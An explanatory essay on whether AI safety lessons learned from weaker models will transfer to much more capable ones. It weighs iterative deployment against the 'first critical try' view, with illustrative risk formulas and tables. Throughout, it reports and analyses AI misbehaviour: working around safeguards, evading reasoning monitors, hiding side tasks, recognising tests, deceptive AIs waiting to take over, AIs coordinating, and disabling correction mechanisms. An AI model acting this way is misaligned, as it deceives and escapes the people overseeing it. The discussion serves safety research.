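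Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. But monitors catch only what they can recognize, and this too may be getting harder. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 similarly reported that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Mowshowitz noted in November. A lower rate of detected misbehavior in a new model could therefore mean that it misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more.

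## Could one large jump in AI capability make earlier lessons useless?

A large jump would probably make some earlier lessons useless, but researchers disagree about whether the most important ones would still apply. Their main concern is a future model so powerful that people could no longer stop or correct it. Developers can't test their methods on such a model without taking the risk they want to avoid, so they will have to rely on what they learned from weaker models.

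### OpenAI's case for continuity

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any mental task, to arrive suddenly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came suddenly, developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems as dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Releasing a system then helps, because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

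The argument depends on four premises:

- Each step is small enough that most lessons carry over.
- Failures are visible.
- People survive the failures and can repair the damage.
- Developers have time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

OpenAI is fairly careful about the first of these, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new training methods. It also borrows the idea of layered defenses from aerospace and nuclear power, so that a serious failure would have to get past every layer. Layers help less when a single cause can make them all fail, as ice did with both engines of the British Airways 777.

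Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the post. He argued that the post subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would be a bad rule for a new generation of models, because nobody can have much evidence about failures that haven't happened yet. But OpenAI's position leaves room for caution. The post mentions limiting risky models to trusted users, and OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

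A recent episode gives the continuity argument some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks and first released to a limited group of the company's staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end before restoring limited access. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real work.

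In this case, the failures were visible and repairable, and OpenAI took the time to learn from them. But the tests it had carried over from earlier models missed the problem. Its ability to notice a new failure and stop protected the company, but this would not work against a model that could hide its failures or resist being stopped.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that such a model is coming and that iterative deployment can't prepare developers for it. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. In the second, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable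 than people, would succeed if it tried.

The book's online supplement, reproduced in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), uses the example of a coworker named Bob. You are considering making Bob dictator of your country, so you first let him play dictator in a small town. He behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can end the experiment, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army.

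An AI that can't succeed at taking over has a similar reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Developers could simulate an opportunity to take over, but they would need to know that the AI thinks about the simulation as it would about a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing this depends on a theory of the AI's mind that nobody can fully test in advance.

Their argument also depends on the premises that an AI or a group of AIs will at some point be able to defeat humanity, that having this option could change how the AI acts, that no safe test can convincingly reproduce the option, and that a failure would leave nobody able to try again.

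The argument does not require AI to improve suddenly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another review of the book, notes that the book's main scenario deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much. Evidence of gradual progress therefore weakens the argument only if it also shows that people could learn enough along the way.

### Lessons that don't transfer and failures nobody can repair

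In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates two questions that are often confused in this debate, whether people could learn from a failure and how likely that failure is. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but the chance is so low that nobody worries. People have also succeeded at much harder things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, by learning enough under safer but similar conditions. The question is whether AI developers can do the same.

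In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses space probes to show how either problem can arise. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This left the lander unable to receive a correction.

Mars Observer, launched in 1992, failed in a new environment. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked into the feed lines during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had reproduced those conditions exactly.

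| | People can repair a failure | Failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **The important lessons carry over** | Another airplane of a familiar model | The first moon landing |
| **An important lesson doesn't carry over** | The first flight of Ariane 5, a design that later flew successfully | Mars Observer |

Yudkowsky and Soares put superintelligence in the bottom right. A simple formula shows how the two problems combine:

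chance of permanent disaster = chance that the methods fail × chance that nobody can repair the failure

If the methods have a 20% chance of failing and half of such failures are beyond repair, the chance of permanent disaster is 10%. A developer can lower it by making failures less likely or making more of them repairable. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) focuses on repair. It argues that developers may be able to catch and fix a misaligned model even if they can't solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as intended.

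Viking 1 shows that this plan has a weakness, because the failure may break the repair mechanism. A powerful misaligned model would also have a reason to disable the mechanism. The plan still seems worthwhile because many misaligned models could be too weak to do that, but it can't completely remove the need to get something right the first time.

### Would there be warnings?

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes the strongest case that there will be warnings before a catastrophe in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He argues that AI's skills will pass human level at different times, so no single moment will separate Before from After. He also expects AI to strengthen society's defenses as it improves. Accidents should, in his view, get larger well before one could kill everyone, and developers can learn from them.

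Barak says a disaster could come without warning only if AIs hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak also objects that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but leaves out all the ones that worked.

Yudkowsky replies in the comments that gradual progress doesn't help if early lessons still have to hold at the end. People can learn from early failures, but not once failure kills them. Yudkowsky compares this to the French defeat in 1940. From 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on lessons from the First World War. French planners thought an army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to bring up troops. Germany attacked through the forest and won. The invasion was continuous and involved many battles, but France couldn't use what it learned to rebuild its defenses.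 This was also a case of negative transfer, since experience had made the planners confident in a plan that no longer worked.

Yudkowsky notes that Chernobyl's design, like those of the reactors that worked, had run for years before the accident. Barak is right that a list of accidents can't establish how often projects fail. But the nuclear industry could learn from Chernobyl because most of the world survived it unharmed.

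Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, offers a different objection in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He argues that a new environment makes old lessons fail only if it differs in a way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky thinks the difference does matter here because a real chance to take over changes an AI's incentives. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. This is a good reason to expect earlier lessons to transfer poorly for an AI that is secretly pursuing its own goals. It is much less relevant to an AI without such goals, and experiments on current models can study whether training produces them.

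Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed account of how warnings could fail. He agrees with Barak that people will probably be able to study deceptive AIs in advance. But in his scenario, AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of capability and can't take over until they reach a much higher one. Developers could study only the deceptive AIs that were bad at hiding, and these might differ in important ways from the ones that were good at it. Barak doubts that a model would hold back so that a successor several generations later could act. Greenblatt asks whether models might do so if they regarded one another as allies.

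Visible failures might not be enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, that people get used to them, so an AI's next escape attempt will no longer be news even if it is slightly more competent than the last. In 2026, OpenAI paused its long-running model and Anthropic searched its records after another company's incident, which is partial evidence against this view. But both companies fixed specific problems and then continued, which is also consistent with each warning leading to a patch while the underlying problem remains.

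It is still unclear how much of the earlier lessons will carry over. Greenblatt calls this a quantitative disagreement and says Yudkowsky's essay has no argument that could determine the amount. A reviewer in Lawfare likewise considers the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system.

### Can weaker models help with stronger ones?

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that preparation with weaker AIs could greatly reduce the risk. People could study how weaker systems go wrong, use them for safety research, and strengthen society's defenses. Marks expects each level of capability to carry some chance of permanent catastrophe, with people preparing again before the next level.

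If ten such levels each carry a 3% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, that chance falls to about 14%, so preparation can be very valuable even if each level is still a critical try.

In one version of this idea, a weak model supervises a stronger one. Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov presented research on this approach in a 2024 talk at OpenAI. In their language experiments, GPT-4 learned from the imperfect answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, yet it outperformed that teacher, typically landing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 wasn't trying to exploit the teacher's mistakes, so we can't infer much from this result about a model that would.

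In another version, AIs do the safety research. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a path to alignment that emphasizes this approach. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt there is a useful middle ground, because an AI able to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to trust. Barak considers this another false choice between two extremes. The middle ground would be most useful if it lasted a long time. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, objects that it implicitly assumes a very fast takeoff, or rise to superintelligence, which would leave little time for AIs to help with the research.

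Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks people may end up depending on this kind of help. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AIs will find the solution as they improve. On this view, current methods are useful mainly because they could make the next few models reliable enough to help find better methods.

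It may also be possible to avoid a critical try. Carlsmith argues that the world should stay strong enough that no single AI could take over, for example through better defenses and a wide distribution of power. Guarding against a group of AIs is harder, because if people need some AIs to restrain others, all of them together might still be able to take over. Developers could try to prevent the AIs from coordinating, but Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent AIs.

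The good behavior of current models is relevant to all these plans, but researchers interpret it differently. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but he titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil also had a major disagreement about how relevant this behavior is to much more powerful AIs.

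### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

Aircraft, chips and reactors can't settle the argument, because AI differs from them in ways that push in both directions:

| How AI differs | Effect on a reset | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model may recognize a test and behave differently | Larger | Matters most if the model has something to hide |
| Developers can't predict a model's behavior from its design | Larger | Tools that read its internal activity may help |
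| New models can arrive within weeks | Larger, if there is little time to learn | Many of them change little |
| Developers can rerun old tests within hours | Smaller | Old tests don't cover new tasks |
| Developers can replace a model for all its users at once | Smaller, because recovery is faster | Impossible once outsiders have their own copies |

An airplane wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. The closest industrial exception is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, and recent models have shown more of it than older ones. When a model recognizes its tests, more testing can make developers more confident even if they learn nothing new about the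 model.

On the other hand, developers can gather evidence far faster than aircraft makers. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million trials without a failure. A thousand copies of a model could run these in 50 hours if each finished one trial a minute. Mowshowitz, in *AI #168* (2026), quotes researchers who say their method can estimate the rate of one-in-a-million failures with 30 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling. Both methods work only for failures that can happen in the test, so they would not reveal what a model would do with a real chance to take over.

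Engineers also understand airplanes better than AI developers understand their models. Engineers can calculate the loads on a new wing from well-established physics, which helps them apply old knowledge to a new design. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many working recipes but didn't know why they worked. Barak replies that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, yet people can use and improve it. Both comparisons fit some of the evidence, because developers can shape a model's ordinary behavior well enough to sell it to hundreds of millions of people, but often can't explain which lesson the model learned or when that lesson will stop applying.

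Developers can quickly find everyday AI failures, such as invented facts or deleted files, and correct every copy of the model. For these failures, AI resets should therefore be easier to recover from than resets in aviation or nuclear power. The comparison is least reassuring for deliberate deception by a very capable model, because fast testing helps little if the model behaves well only in tests.

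### Many small steps against one large step

The carry-over formula from the L-1011 study can show when small steps help. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured a carry-over share for AI safety.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of safety experience with its current model, and failures per task fall by 20% each time experience doubles. It wants to build a much more capable model in five small steps or one large one. The share of experience that carries over, θ, is 0.8 for each small step. If the losses compound, θ for the large step is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

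The small steps produce four models before the final one. If the developer learns 20 units from each, it returns to 100 units before every new step and reaches the final model with 80. The table compares this with other routes, ignoring any decay over time and assuming that the new model isn't inherently harder to make safe.

| Route | New experience gained on the way | Usable experience at the end | Failures per task, compared with the old model |
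|---|---|---|---|
| Five small steps, learning 20 units from each intermediate model | 80 | 80 | 7% more |
| One large step, after learning 80 more units from the old model | 80 | 59 | 19% more |
| Five small steps, learning 5 units from each intermediate model | 20 | 45 | 30% more |
| Five small steps with no learning between them | 0 | 33 | 43% more |
| One large step with no further learning | 0 | 33 | 43% more |

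Several small steps are better than one large step even when the developer does the same amount of learning, because most of the lessons then come from models closer to the final one. But five small steps taken without any learning are no better than one large step. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on what developers learn between models as well as on gradual progress.

Greenblatt's scenario is similar to the fourth row. If AIs become good at hiding their intentions five steps before they can take over, developers may learn nothing new about deception during those steps, even if the steps take a long time.

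Yudkowsky and Soares in effect say that θ is very low at the last step, at least for the lessons that matter. If θ were 0.2 at that step and 0.8 at the others, a developer on the first route would arrive with 20 units instead of 80, and failures would be 68% more common than with the old model. Smaller steps earlier would not prevent that loss. Barak in effect expects no step to have such a low θ.

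The formula also treats failures as temporary setbacks in gaining experience. If the first serious failure is permanent, the developer never reaches the lower part of the curve, so the chance of that failure matters much more than how fast later models would improve.

### Is there enough time to learn?

AI is already speeding up AI research, which could leave less time between steps. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR, an evaluation group that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

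Patel expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, a single year of progress could be enough for AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

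Learning from failures can be slow even now. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. At OpenAI's recent pace of one safety report every three weeks, about ten launches would happen in that time. If development became twice as fast but detection didn't, there would be about 20. Many of those launches would be minor, but any lesson from the incident would come too late for all of them.

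AI can also speed up safety work by searching records for incidents or writing new tests. But some lessons take time because they depend on how users adapt to a model or how attackers learn to misuse it. If the fastest progress happens inside companies before any public launch, developers won't have outside users to learn from.

Christiano wants AI companies to pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. According to that summary, Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers instead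 go as fast as they can.

A pause would give developers time to learn from the models they already have. In the example, that could move them from the last row of the table to the second, where the same large step raises failures by 19% instead of 43%. A pause would help less with lessons that developers can't learn from current models, unless researchers used the time to develop a better theory of how AI systems think.
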